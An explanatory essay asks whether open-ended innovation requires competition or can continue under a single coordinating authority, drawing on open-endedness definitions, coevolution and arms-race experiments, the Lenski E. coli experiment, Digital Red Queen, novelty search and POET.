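# Does open-ended innovation need competition, or can it continue under coordination?

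## What do open-ended innovation, competition and coordination mean?

An innovation is a new thing or method that works and that others can use or build on. Many processes produce innovations for a while and then stop. Life on Earth and human technology have not stopped yet. Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new things without settling down or repeating itself. Both life and technology developed under competition, as organisms outbred one another, firms took one another's customers and states fought. People disagree about how much of the innovation came from competition, and so about whether a world under one coordinating authority could keep innovating.

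Suppose a single world authority collects the taxes and pays for all research. It sees every proposal, avoids duplicate laboratories and can fund projects that take a century. But if it loses interest in a field, nobody else has the money to pursue it. Now suppose a dozen powers each pay for their own research and each fears falling behind. They repeat much of one another's work, keep secrets and spend a good deal on weapons. But when one of them drops a promising field, another may pick it up, and a power whose science stagnates risks losing its place to a more innovative one.

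In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets under democratic government as the way to run even the far future, partly because firms that innovate capture profits while firms that stagnate lose their place to others. They defend markets more than rivalry between great powers, and the civilisation they imagine has layers of federation and some shared constitutional rules. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related worry in *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that biospheres and industries with many firms tend to accumulate innovations, while single organisms, firms, empires and large software systems tend to decay, and he asks which group global governance resembles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that a unified world order must be rigid or unimaginative.

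A single authority might also emerge without anyone choosing it. In one scenario from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) gets so far ahead of everyone else that it becomes the world's government in practice. The note presents this as one of several possibilities, and its likelihood depends on how fast AI progresses and how concentrated AI development remains.

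### Open-endedness

The study of open-endedness developed in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems, mostly in software, to learn how life works. The main example of open-endedness is biological evolution, which has produced about a trillion microbial species alone, according to an estimate cited in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). That paper describes the subject as the creative production of ongoing novelty. Later descriptions add conditions. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes open-ended systems as producing outcomes that are both novel and increasingly complex "without settling into equilibrium". *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that diversity or complexity should have no built-in upper bound, but notes that the field has no full consensus on a definition.

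Open-ended innovation is hard to define largely because it is unclear which novelty counts. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple system, devised by Hintze, that generates new entities forever, but the entities are all statistically much alike. Nobody would call that inventive, so they require *interesting* new kinds of entities and interactions, and admit that the word is vague and subjective. They list three other things an open-ended system might keep generating: changes in how readily lineages can evolve, major transitions in which separate reproducing things merge into a larger one, and shifts in what the parts of a system mean to each other. These categories overlap, and Packard and colleagues could not agree on how best to define them.

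In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the idea more exact by adding an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be organisms, scientific papers or strategies for a game. The observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time $T$. The size of the prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

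*Novelty:* for every $t$ and every $T>t$ there is a still later $T'>T$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a harder one to predict comes after it.

*Learnability:* for every $T$ and every $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The more history the observer has studied, the better the prediction of any given artifact.

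Physics illustrates open-ended innovation. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. But reading each body of work would make the next less surprising.

Random noise is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine a television showing pure static. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later frames are no harder to predict, on average, than earlier ones, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, the frames become surprising again, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

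An optimisation that has reached its goal is not open-ended either. Suppose a program designs AI systems, and its only goal is to produce one that passes the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The search might be very ingenious, but once the goal is met, the program need not produce anything new. An observer who has seen the winning design can predict that later outputs will be copies of it.

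Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play at Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. An average player would find plenty that was new, but would at some point stop being able to learn from it. This matters when comparing whole worlds, because if a civilisation's science outran what its human members could follow, it would stop being open-ended for them but still be open-ended for a cleverer observer.

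There is also a gap in the definition, which Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out: a system can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting any better at anything. Their own definition brings in usefulness. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, often a noisy one, without knowing beforehand which actions pay. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the chosen action and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward, then the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is

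$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

where $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much information the action carries about the environment. Put plainly, $B_\rho$ is the least an agent has to know in order to do that well. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ steps, grows at least in proportion to $T$. Useful knowledge has to keep arriving, at a rate that does not fade.

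Even an endless row of slot machines does not meet this standard if each machine's average payout is an independent draw from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent never exceeds the logarithm of $T$. Zhu and Van Roy suggest that the machines are too loosely connected for knowledge of one to help much with the others. Unlimited rewards are not enough to meet the standard, and they are not necessary, since one environment that meets it gives rewards of only zero or one.

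The example they prove open-ended is an infinite row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reward when on, and the amounts come from a bell curve centred on minus one, so only about one in six is worth turning on. An agent that tries to learn the whole row at once runs up unlimited losses, while one that stays within a fixed stretch soon has nothing useful left to learn. An agent succeeds if it masters a short stretch and then keeps lengthening it.

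That agent is alone in the model, so open-ended learning does not logically require competition, at least under this definition. The result is limited, because the agent's designers supply the schedule for lengthening the stretch, whereas a real authority would have to find its own. The theory also covers only bandit problems so far. Open-endedness in this sense is a property of the environment, which discussions of inventive societies tend to obscure. No way of organising the searchers, competitive or coordinated, can sustain useful discovery once nothing useful is left to learn.

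### The parts of competition

*Productivity and competition* (2015), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses a standard definition of competition, "a process of rivalry between suppliers". *Concepts of Competition* (Vickers, 1995) separates three effects of that process: incentives for efficiency inside organisations, selection between more and less efficient organisations, and innovation. The CMA's later review, *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2025), uses much the same division. It reports that some studies find that changes within firms matter most for productivity, while others find that the growth of strong firms at the expense of weak ones matters most.

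Those are divisions of what competition *does*. To compare a unified world with a divided one it helps to divide up what competition *is*, because a unified world might keep some of the ingredients and lose others. Three of them usually come together:

- **Independent search:** several searchers choose for themselves what to try, so that their mistakes are not all the same.
- **Rivalry:** one party's gain of a prize, resource or position is another's loss.
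- **Replacement:** a better performer takes over the place or resources of a worse one, with or without its consent.

In the market that Goldstein and Salib describe, firms decide for themselves what to make, compete for the same customers, and go out of business if they fall behind. But each of these three features can occur without the other two.

A hundred chemists would be searching independently if a foundation gave each of them an income for life, let them choose their own subjects and published whatever they found. They would search in a hundred directions. One chemist's success would not harm another, and nobody would lose a post for failing.

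An arms race that never turns into war can involve only rivalry. Suppose two states build the same missile from copied plans, and each tries to have more of them than the other. A gain in relative strength for one is a loss for the other, but neither tries anything the other has not tried, and neither takes over the other's territory or budget. Bostrom (2005) remarks in *What is a Singleton?* that such races are costly even without a war.

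According to Hanson, large software programs become so tangled with successive changes that their owners almost always discard them eventually and have new ones written from scratch. The better program replaces the worse. If one owner commissions both and one team writes to one specification, this replacement involves no competition between parties and no independent search.

### Coordination, singletons and multipolar worlds

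Coordination means adjusting many activities to one another through a common plan, rule or authority. Coordination and competition usually contain each other, so they are not simply opposites. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, that governments have usually faced competition at larger scales and often use it at smaller ones. For example, a ministry may run a contest between laboratories while its state competes with a neighboring one.

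If the outermost layer of competition disappears, the result is a *singleton*. Bostrom, who introduced the term, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

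Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers much more than the dictator or vast bureaucracy that the word tends to suggest. A democratic world republic could be a singleton. So could a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce, if it coordinated behaviour worldwide. A superintelligent machine could also be one, even if it handled only security and a few other minimal tasks and people hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

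A singleton also need not be a *planner*, a single decision-maker that allocates resources among projects. The world authority in the opening example, which pays for all research, is both. A minimal enforcer that left research to universities and firms would be only a singleton. The definition of a singleton leaves room for a form of each of the three ingredients: independent search, rivalry under rules, and the replacement of one firm or laboratory by another. It even allows voters in a world republic to remove their leaders. It excludes an outsider or a rebel overtaking the top authority against its will. Much of the disagreement about singletons is over how much innovation depends on that possibility.

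A *multipolar world* has two or more independent powers, none able to control the rest. Scholars of international relations often call a world with two powers "bipolar" and reserve "multipolar" for three or more. But some writers use "multipolar" for any world with more than one power, according to the EA Forum (2021) entry on polarity, and that broader sense is more useful here.

A world with several powers may not pursue several lines of search. Hanson thinks policy is already converging across countries on pandemics, medicine, finance, schools, nuclear power and aviation, because policymakers belong to an increasingly integrated global community and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. If two hundred states all licensed the same reactors and funded the same kinds of research, the world would be multipolar but might still search less widely than a singleton that valued variety.

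### Whether novelty continues, and how fast

Whether new things keep appearing is a separate question from how fast they appear and how varied they are, though people who argue about innovation under competition often conflate the two. A system can keep producing new things slowly or with little variety, and it can also produce varied things quickly for a while and then stop.

A system can innovate quickly for a limited time or slowly without end. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept acquiring new skills for about a month and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the tasks and of the agent's network. They call such a system finitely open-ended, to distinguish it from one that stays open-ended over any length of time. Their novelty condition requires only that a less predictable artifact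 eventually appear, so a civilisation with one real surprise every ten thousand years could satisfy it. Zhu and Van Roy's definition is stricter because it requires a lasting rate of innovation.

Hughes and colleagues warn that a system can be open-ended and still leave large parts of its field unexplored. Their example is programs built on AlphaZero's design, which are strong but can be beaten by simple strategies that amateurs can learn. Packard and colleagues report a related distinction that biologists make, between innovations that make an organism more efficient at its present way of life and innovations that open up a new one. A world might produce gains in efficiency indefinitely but rarely produce new ways of life.

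Most of the available evidence is about the speed and variety of innovation. Economists can compare productivity or patents across more and less competitive industries over a few decades, but a few decades of data cannot show that a process will never stop. Useful ideas may also run out under any arrangement. Goldstein and Salib take this possibility seriously, citing research on whether good ideas are getting harder to find. As a counterpoint, they cite Nielsen's argument that discovering a field's fundamental laws may be only the start of its inventive period, as the theory of computation was for computing. If ideas do run out, a competitive world and a coordinated one that both search well enough will eventually find the same ideas, and will differ only in how soon they find them and what they sacrifice along the way.

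## Does rivalry keep evolving populations inventive?

Biologists have an explanation for how rivals might keep innovating indefinitely. Suppose foxes hunt rabbits, and a mutation makes some rabbits faster. The mutation spreads because the foxes catch the slower rabbits. Foxes that used to eat well now go hungry, so a mutation for quieter stalking, which made little difference before, gives foxes an advantage and spreads. Speed then protects the rabbits less, and sharper hearing becomes useful. The rabbits end up no safer and the foxes no better fed, but both have changed, and each change has given the other species a new problem.

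Biologists call this process coevolution, or an arms race when both sides keep escalating. The *Red Queen hypothesis*, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973, is the more general idea that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their place among others that are evolving too. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

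A laboratory comparison supports the idea over a short period. In *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, researchers let a virus and the bacteria it infects evolve together. At the molecular level, the virus kept evolving 3.4 times as fast as the same virus without coevolution, whose evolution seemed to slow after 94 generations. But the coevolving virus went through only 163 generations, and a genome can change quickly without producing much that is new.

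Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, lists five things that open-ended evolution needs. Four are organisms sturdy enough to reproduce, a practically unlimited range of possible organisms, parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves, and mutations that lead from one workable design to another. The other is a continuing drive, which requires something that favours some variants over others. Scarcity is enough, because organisms that make better use of limited food or space leave more offspring. Which designs are favoured must also keep changing, or evolution stops at the best design within reach. Neighbouring organisms keep changing which designs are favoured as they evolve.

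Rivalry alone can therefore drive continued evolution, but Taylor allows for other drives. Environmental conditions can select among organisms without any contest between them, and organisms that alter their surroundings or migrate can change which traits are advantageous. According to Taylor, arms races push towards greater complexity, while some other drives produce only change.

### Crowding as a push towards complexity

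Complexity is expensive, and a half-developed organ costs energy before it is much use. Ispolatov, Alekseeva and Doebeli (2019), in *Competition-driven evolution of organismal complexity*, built a model in which crowding gets organisms past this difficulty. Each organism has one or more traits, such as the ability to digest a particular substance, and the environment can support $K(x)$ organisms with traits $x$. Take a population of these that pays no cost for complexity, and a rare mutant with traits $y$. The mutant's numbers grow at the rate

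$$f(x,y)=\beta(y)-\frac{\alpha(x,y)\,K(x)}{K(y)}.$$

$\beta(y)$ is the mutant's birth rate, and $\alpha(x,y)$ measures how strongly the residents compete with it, from 1 if they are identical to it down towards 0 if they are very different. A fully developed new trait raises $K(y)$, but it also lowers the birth rate, by about 15% in one simulation. The birth rate falls before most of the increase in $K(y)$ occurs.

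While there are few species, a mutant can escape competition with its relatives more easily by varying a trait it already has. In the same simulation, the first trait has room for only four species. Once they fill it, competitors on both sides push a newcomer in opposite directions, and it can escape them all only by developing a second trait. Their combined pressure drives it through the early stage, when the new trait is still a disadvantage. The second trait opens up a niche with few direct rivals. New species multiply there, evolution slows as they fill it, and crowding eventually forces some of them to develop a third trait.

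When Ispolatov and colleagues removed the initial disadvantage of new traits, populations expanded into every available trait at once, so crowding makes the difference only when a new trait is harmful at first and useful later. The model explains how rivalry can push a population through the harmful stage, but it assumes the later benefit, because it contains just five traits, all useful by design. Its organisms also innovate by getting away from their rivals, which is rather different from the foxes and rabbits.

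### Parasites and hide-and-seek

Computer scientists were already using arms races for design in 1990. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions for putting numbers in order. Each instruction compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Shorter lists are better. For sixteen numbers, human designers had cut the length from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, bred 65,536 networks at a time, letting the half that sorted best produce the next generation. One design, or a few equally good ones, took over early, and then progress usually stopped. The best network found this way used 65 comparisons.

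Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, scored by how many the network at its location failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed the flaw multiplied, and the popular design lost its advantage. Runs with parasites showed no tendency to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network used 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

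Part of this gain came from more efficient testing, because the parasites no longer tested networks on inputs that nearly all of them could sort. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but described only the evolving tests in detail. So it is unclear how much of the benefit required a rival and how much would have come from any changing set of tests.

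Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI got a longer chain of inventions by training simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, seekers earned one when a seeker could, and no agent earned anything for touching the objects.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. After another 75 million the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The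 hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

That made six stages, and Baker and colleagues thought this environment was unlikely to yield more because it allows only a limited range of strategies. But the contest did direct the agents towards useful objects. Agents rewarded instead for reaching unfamiliar situations moved the boxes much less when unfamiliarity was judged on everything they could observe.

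A single set of neural-network weights controlled both the hiders and the seekers. Separate networks also reached all six stages but needed more games. Rivalry can therefore work without independent searchers, since one learner can play against itself and a coordinating authority, here a research team, can control both sides.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment have evolved without any designed enemy. Richard Lenski started the experiment in 1988 with twelve separate flasks of *E. coli*, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). Every day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose, and the bacteria compete for the glucose. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the team had just frozen samples from generation 82,500.

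*Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that all twelve populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although biologists might once have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. Useful mutations often didn't drive their competitors extinct, though Lenski's team had assumed that each one would. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the twelve populations split into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. In the best-studied flask, one type grows faster on glucose, while the other survives better after the glucose has run out and feeds on acetate, a waste product of growth. Each has an advantage when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* notes that both kept evolving for more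 than 14,000 generations without a third strain replacing them.

The most famous innovation came after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate. The medium had always contained citrate to help the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food under these conditions. The citrate eaters gained a large supply of food that no other bacteria in the flask could use. According to Barrick, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by 2024.

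Members of each of the twelve populations competed for the same sugar, so rivalry cannot explain why only one population made the discovery. Chance mutations probably explain much of the difference. It helped that twelve populations were evolving separately, without competing with one another, because this gave the right mutations more chances to appear.

### How arms races stall

Researchers who try to produce arms races often fail, and one common failure is cycling. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, give the example of a robot that evolves to dodge an attacker by going left. The attacker starts moving left as well, so the robot evolves to go right and loses its old skill. When the attacker switches to the right, the robot is again unable to dodge it. Both sides keep adapting, as the Red Queen hypothesis requires, but neither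 becomes more capable overall.

Stanley and Miikkulainen's remedy was to let the robots' neural networks grow, so that evolution could add a new skill and keep the old one. In duels, robots with growing networks evolved much more sophisticated strategies than robots with fixed-size networks. Keeping old champions as opponents can also prolong an arms race, but Stanley and Miikkulainen warn that evolution eventually exhausts any fixed space of designs.

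An arms race can also stall when one side gets too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. If the rabbits become so good that no fox ever catches one, every fox does equally badly, and selection can't favour the slightly better hunters. The rabbits then face no pressure to improve either. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the parasites less virulent, so that total victory no longer earns them the highest score. It reports promising results on sorting networks, which suggests that limiting the reward for winning may make an arms race last longer.

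Sometimes the two sides are not really competing. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), researchers evolved written rules for groups of language-model agents, some of which cooperated while others exploited them. In one simulated world, the researchers first scored each side separately and found no measurable contest until they began scoring each side by its lead over the other. In a simpler game, both sides improved greatly over 30 generations and then settled at nearly equal scores.

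Even healthy competition can converge on one strategy. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) evolved simulated predator and prey robots in 30 runs, selecting only for success. In 23 runs, the predators converged on driving around at full speed until they saw the prey, then chasing it. Lying in wait by a wall worked about as well, but predators explored it in only one run. The researchers found a wider range of good strategies when they used novelty search, which also selects for behaving differently from earlier robots.

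### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race on a larger scale, between programs written by a language model. These short programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which they share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and try to crash one another. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, copy itself around the memory or search for enemies before attacking. At each time step the surviving warriors split a fixed reward equally, so a warrior scores by staying alive and by crashing the others.

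The procedure starts with one warrior, $w_0$. In round $t$ the researchers search for the warrior that does best, on average, in battle with all the earlier champions:

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big].$$

The winner joins the list of opponents, and the next round begins. Within a round, the language model writes new warriors and modifies old ones, and an algorithm called MAP-Elites decides which to keep. It sorts them into a grid by how many parallel threads they start and how much of the memory they use, and keeps the best warrior in each cell. Because a warrior can be replaced only by one that behaves similarly, an unusual but mediocre warrior can survive long enough to be developed into a good one.

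For comparison, the researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them, because it had specialized in exploiting one opponent.

The researchers then ran many rounds, starting from 96 different human warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. The champions grew more general, meaning that they beat or tied a larger share of these unfamiliar opponents as the rounds went on. Champions that had started from different warriors also came to do well and badly against the same opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do similar jobs.

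This convergence was weak: it showed up only statistically, over many runs, and on the researchers' fitted curve it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Behaviour also changed less from round to round within each run. That is less surprising, because the tenth champion is only one of ten opponents and so changes the next warrior's problem much less than the first champion did.

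However, memory of past opponents clearly reduced cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten past champions than when it faced only the latest. There seems to be a trade-off, since a longer memory also makes the problem change more slowly.

Variety within the search also mattered. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all warriors competed for one place, performance dropped, especially in later rounds. The arms race worked better when most warriors did not have to compete with most of the others.

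The experiment leaves out much of what happens in nature. It follows a single line of champions, and earlier champions never adapt to later ones. The rules and the memory also stay fixed, so no warrior can discover a new food source the way the citrate eaters did. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together in a shared ecosystem, which might weaken the convergence.

### Pressure and variety

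Rivalry put these populations under pressure to keep changing, and it made the Core War champions robust against opponents they had never faced. It did not reliably make populations varied, and variety seems to depend a good deal on who competes with whom.

Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, simulated patterns of cells that copy themselves over one another on a grid. When any pattern could meet any other and the one with the higher fixed score always won, a single type usually took over almost everything. When patterns could meet only their neighbours, different regions evolved differently. The number of distinct patterns was highest when about 40% of contests depended on the pairing, so that a pattern could beat one rival and lose to another without having an overall rank. The circular relationships that Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce are useful here because they stop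 any one pattern from beating all the rest. But when every contest depended on the pairing, the patterns stayed small and simple.

Grid-wide contests had a different problem on grids more than about 300 cells across, where one structure often grew until it filled roughly 65% of the space. Larger structures made more copies because they entered more contests, so size came to matter more than score. Rivalry continued in these runs, but one structure did most of the copying.

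Variety also depends on which models do the searching. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, extended Digital Red Queen by having four language models evolve warriors in parallel and exchange their champions. Four different models filled 80.6% of the grid of possible behaviours, while four copies of one model filled 59.0% and a single model filled 63.0%, all with about the same number of model calls. The result covers only Core War. But the warriors faced rivals in all three arrangements, so the extra variety must have come from the differences between the models.

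## Can novelty continue without rivalry?

The bacteria that began to eat citrate found a food of their own instead of outcompeting their neighbours for glucose. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists who work on artificial evolution, think that evolution innovates largely by escaping competition in this way. An organism that finds a new way to live avoids its competitors and gains resources that no other organism was using.

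Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that strong selection can hold innovation back because a new way of life often works badly at first, and strong selection eliminates it before it can improve. They cite several biologists who doubt that selection explains why life became more complex. Stephen Jay Gould, for instance, argued that life began close to the least complexity a reproducing cell can have, so random drift was bound to produce some more complex organisms. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this view is controversial. In the crowding model of Ispolatov and colleagues, by contrast, pressure from rivals carries new traits through their harmful early stage.

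In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) connect the idea of escape to the economist Herbert Simon's remark that organisms adapt well enough to get by and generally do not optimise. Grass and grasshoppers both get by, and there is no single scale on which one is better. If most organisms only need to be good enough for their own niche, life can accumulate new ways of living without any of them outcompeting the rest.

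### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley turned this idea into an algorithm called *novelty search*, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. They designed it for problems in which moving towards the goal leads away from the solution. With a woven finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, and you have to push them together to get free. A search that rewarded every outward movement would never find this solution.

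The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Compare that behaviour with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

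$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

3. Let the candidates with the highest novelty reproduce, with mutations.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.

Suppose the candidates are two-legged robots. At first they all fall over, and a robot scores well by falling in an unusual way. Once the archive contains most of the ways to fall, a robot can do something new only by staying up a little longer. Eventually some robots walk, even though walking was not the goal.

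The main test used a maze with dead ends that lead close to the exit. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical goal-directed search that scored each robot by how near the exit it stopped. The goal-directed search filled the dead ends with robots and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, while selecting robots at random solved it in 4 and novelty search solved it in 39.

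Both methods always solved an easier maze, but goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials as novelty search. Novelty search also did better at walking. Over 50 runs, its best robots covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance.

Novelty search still involves some rivalry. Only the most novel candidates reproduce, so one robot's success still displaces another, and a robot becomes less novel when others stop nearby. The algorithm replaces competition on task performance with competition on novelty.

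### A central record

The archive also makes novelty search a form of coordination, because one program keeps a record of what the population has done, and that record determines what counts as new for every searcher. A funding agency would work similarly if it kept a register of past projects and funded the proposals that least resembled them.

Such a record has to stay current. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) studied how novelty search affects *evolvability*, the capacity to produce varied offspring. They generated thousands of mutants from each robot and measured how many different outcomes the mutants reached and how evenly they were spread across them. In one experiment, they interrupted novelty search to replace the whole population with random robots, then resumed it. Evolvability soon recovered if the record kept updating, but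 stayed low if they froze it. With a frozen record, the same places went on counting as new however many robots had gathered there, so a robot's descendants could keep scoring high without reaching anywhere different.

The record also depends on how people choose to describe behaviour. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot's behaviour by the direction it faces at the end. A robot could produce every possible behaviour under this description by turning on the spot.

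Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions of their own. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid did little harm. With only sixteen squares, novelty search still solved the maze, though it took about three times as long. Recording only the distance from the exit made robots on opposite sides of it look identical, and the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search did worst when they removed two of the outer walls. Robots could then be novel by wandering into empty space, and the search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than goal-directed search, which solved it in 2.

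A weakness of coordinated novelty is that every searcher depends on the same description of what counts as different, so they all have the same blind spots. Chemists who disagreed about which questions were new would at least miss different things.

Later researchers have reduced the problem. Doncieux and colleagues cite methods that construct the description of behaviour automatically, and Lehman and Stanley mention a general measure of difference that Gomez based on information theory. But people still choose the method. Taylor (2018) points out in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* that novelty search still evaluates organisms from outside. A programmer's standard can change only in the ways the programmer allowed for. In nature, the standard can evolve because the organisms and their surroundings determine which organisms reproduce.

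### Problems and solvers that need each other

Brant and Stanley (2017) used an algorithm called *minimal criterion coevolution* to evolve mazes together with the neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The algorithm does not rank the networks or mazes that qualify, and it uses no archive or description of behaviour. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and of successful routes through them.

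This coevolution differs from the arms races between foxes and rabbits or between sorting networks and their parasites. A maze can reproduce only if some network solves it, whereas Hillis's parasites scored by making networks fail. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) presents the minimal criterion as an alternative to the usual competitive picture of evolution. The criterion is the least an organism must do to have offspring, regardless of how well it does compared with others.

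Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, note that once a network solves a maze, there is no pressure for it to solve that maze well. The algorithm also rejects any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice, so the mazes get harder only by drift.

POET is their attempt to keep the variety and add some mastery. It maintains a list of up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The first course is flat. The program then keeps doing three things:

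- It mutates courses whose walkers are doing well, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to unfamiliar ones. When the list is full, the oldest courses go.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries out walkers from other courses. If one of them does better than the resident, a copy of it takes the resident's place.

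In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. The program made a new course with small stumps and put a copy of this walker on it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The program later copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it never learned to stand with further practice on flat ground.

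Wang and colleagues then tested whether walkers could master the difficult courses that POET had invented and solved through more direct training. New walkers trained only on such a course learned to stop before the first serious obstacle, because they lost points for falling. On three of these courses their best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed for a solution. Training on a series of gradually harder courses leading directly to the target, with as much computing as POET had used, often worked for the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. The comparison favours POET to some extent, because Wang and colleagues picked targets that POET had already solved, and POET cannot be set to master a course chosen in advance.

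Walkers in POET don't race or obstruct each other, but a walker transferred from one course can replace the resident of another. In each of three long runs, about half of some 19,000 attempted replacements succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched these transfers off, POET solved none of the most difficult class of courses. This stopped both the spread of useful skills and the removal of stuck residents, so it is unclear which mattered more. A single program made all the comparisons and replacements, so at least in this small world, a coordinator could get the benefit of replacement by replacing its own projects.

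### Evolvability without winners

Novelty search and POET are both designed to favour novelty. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) goes further, using models in which no organism is better than any other.

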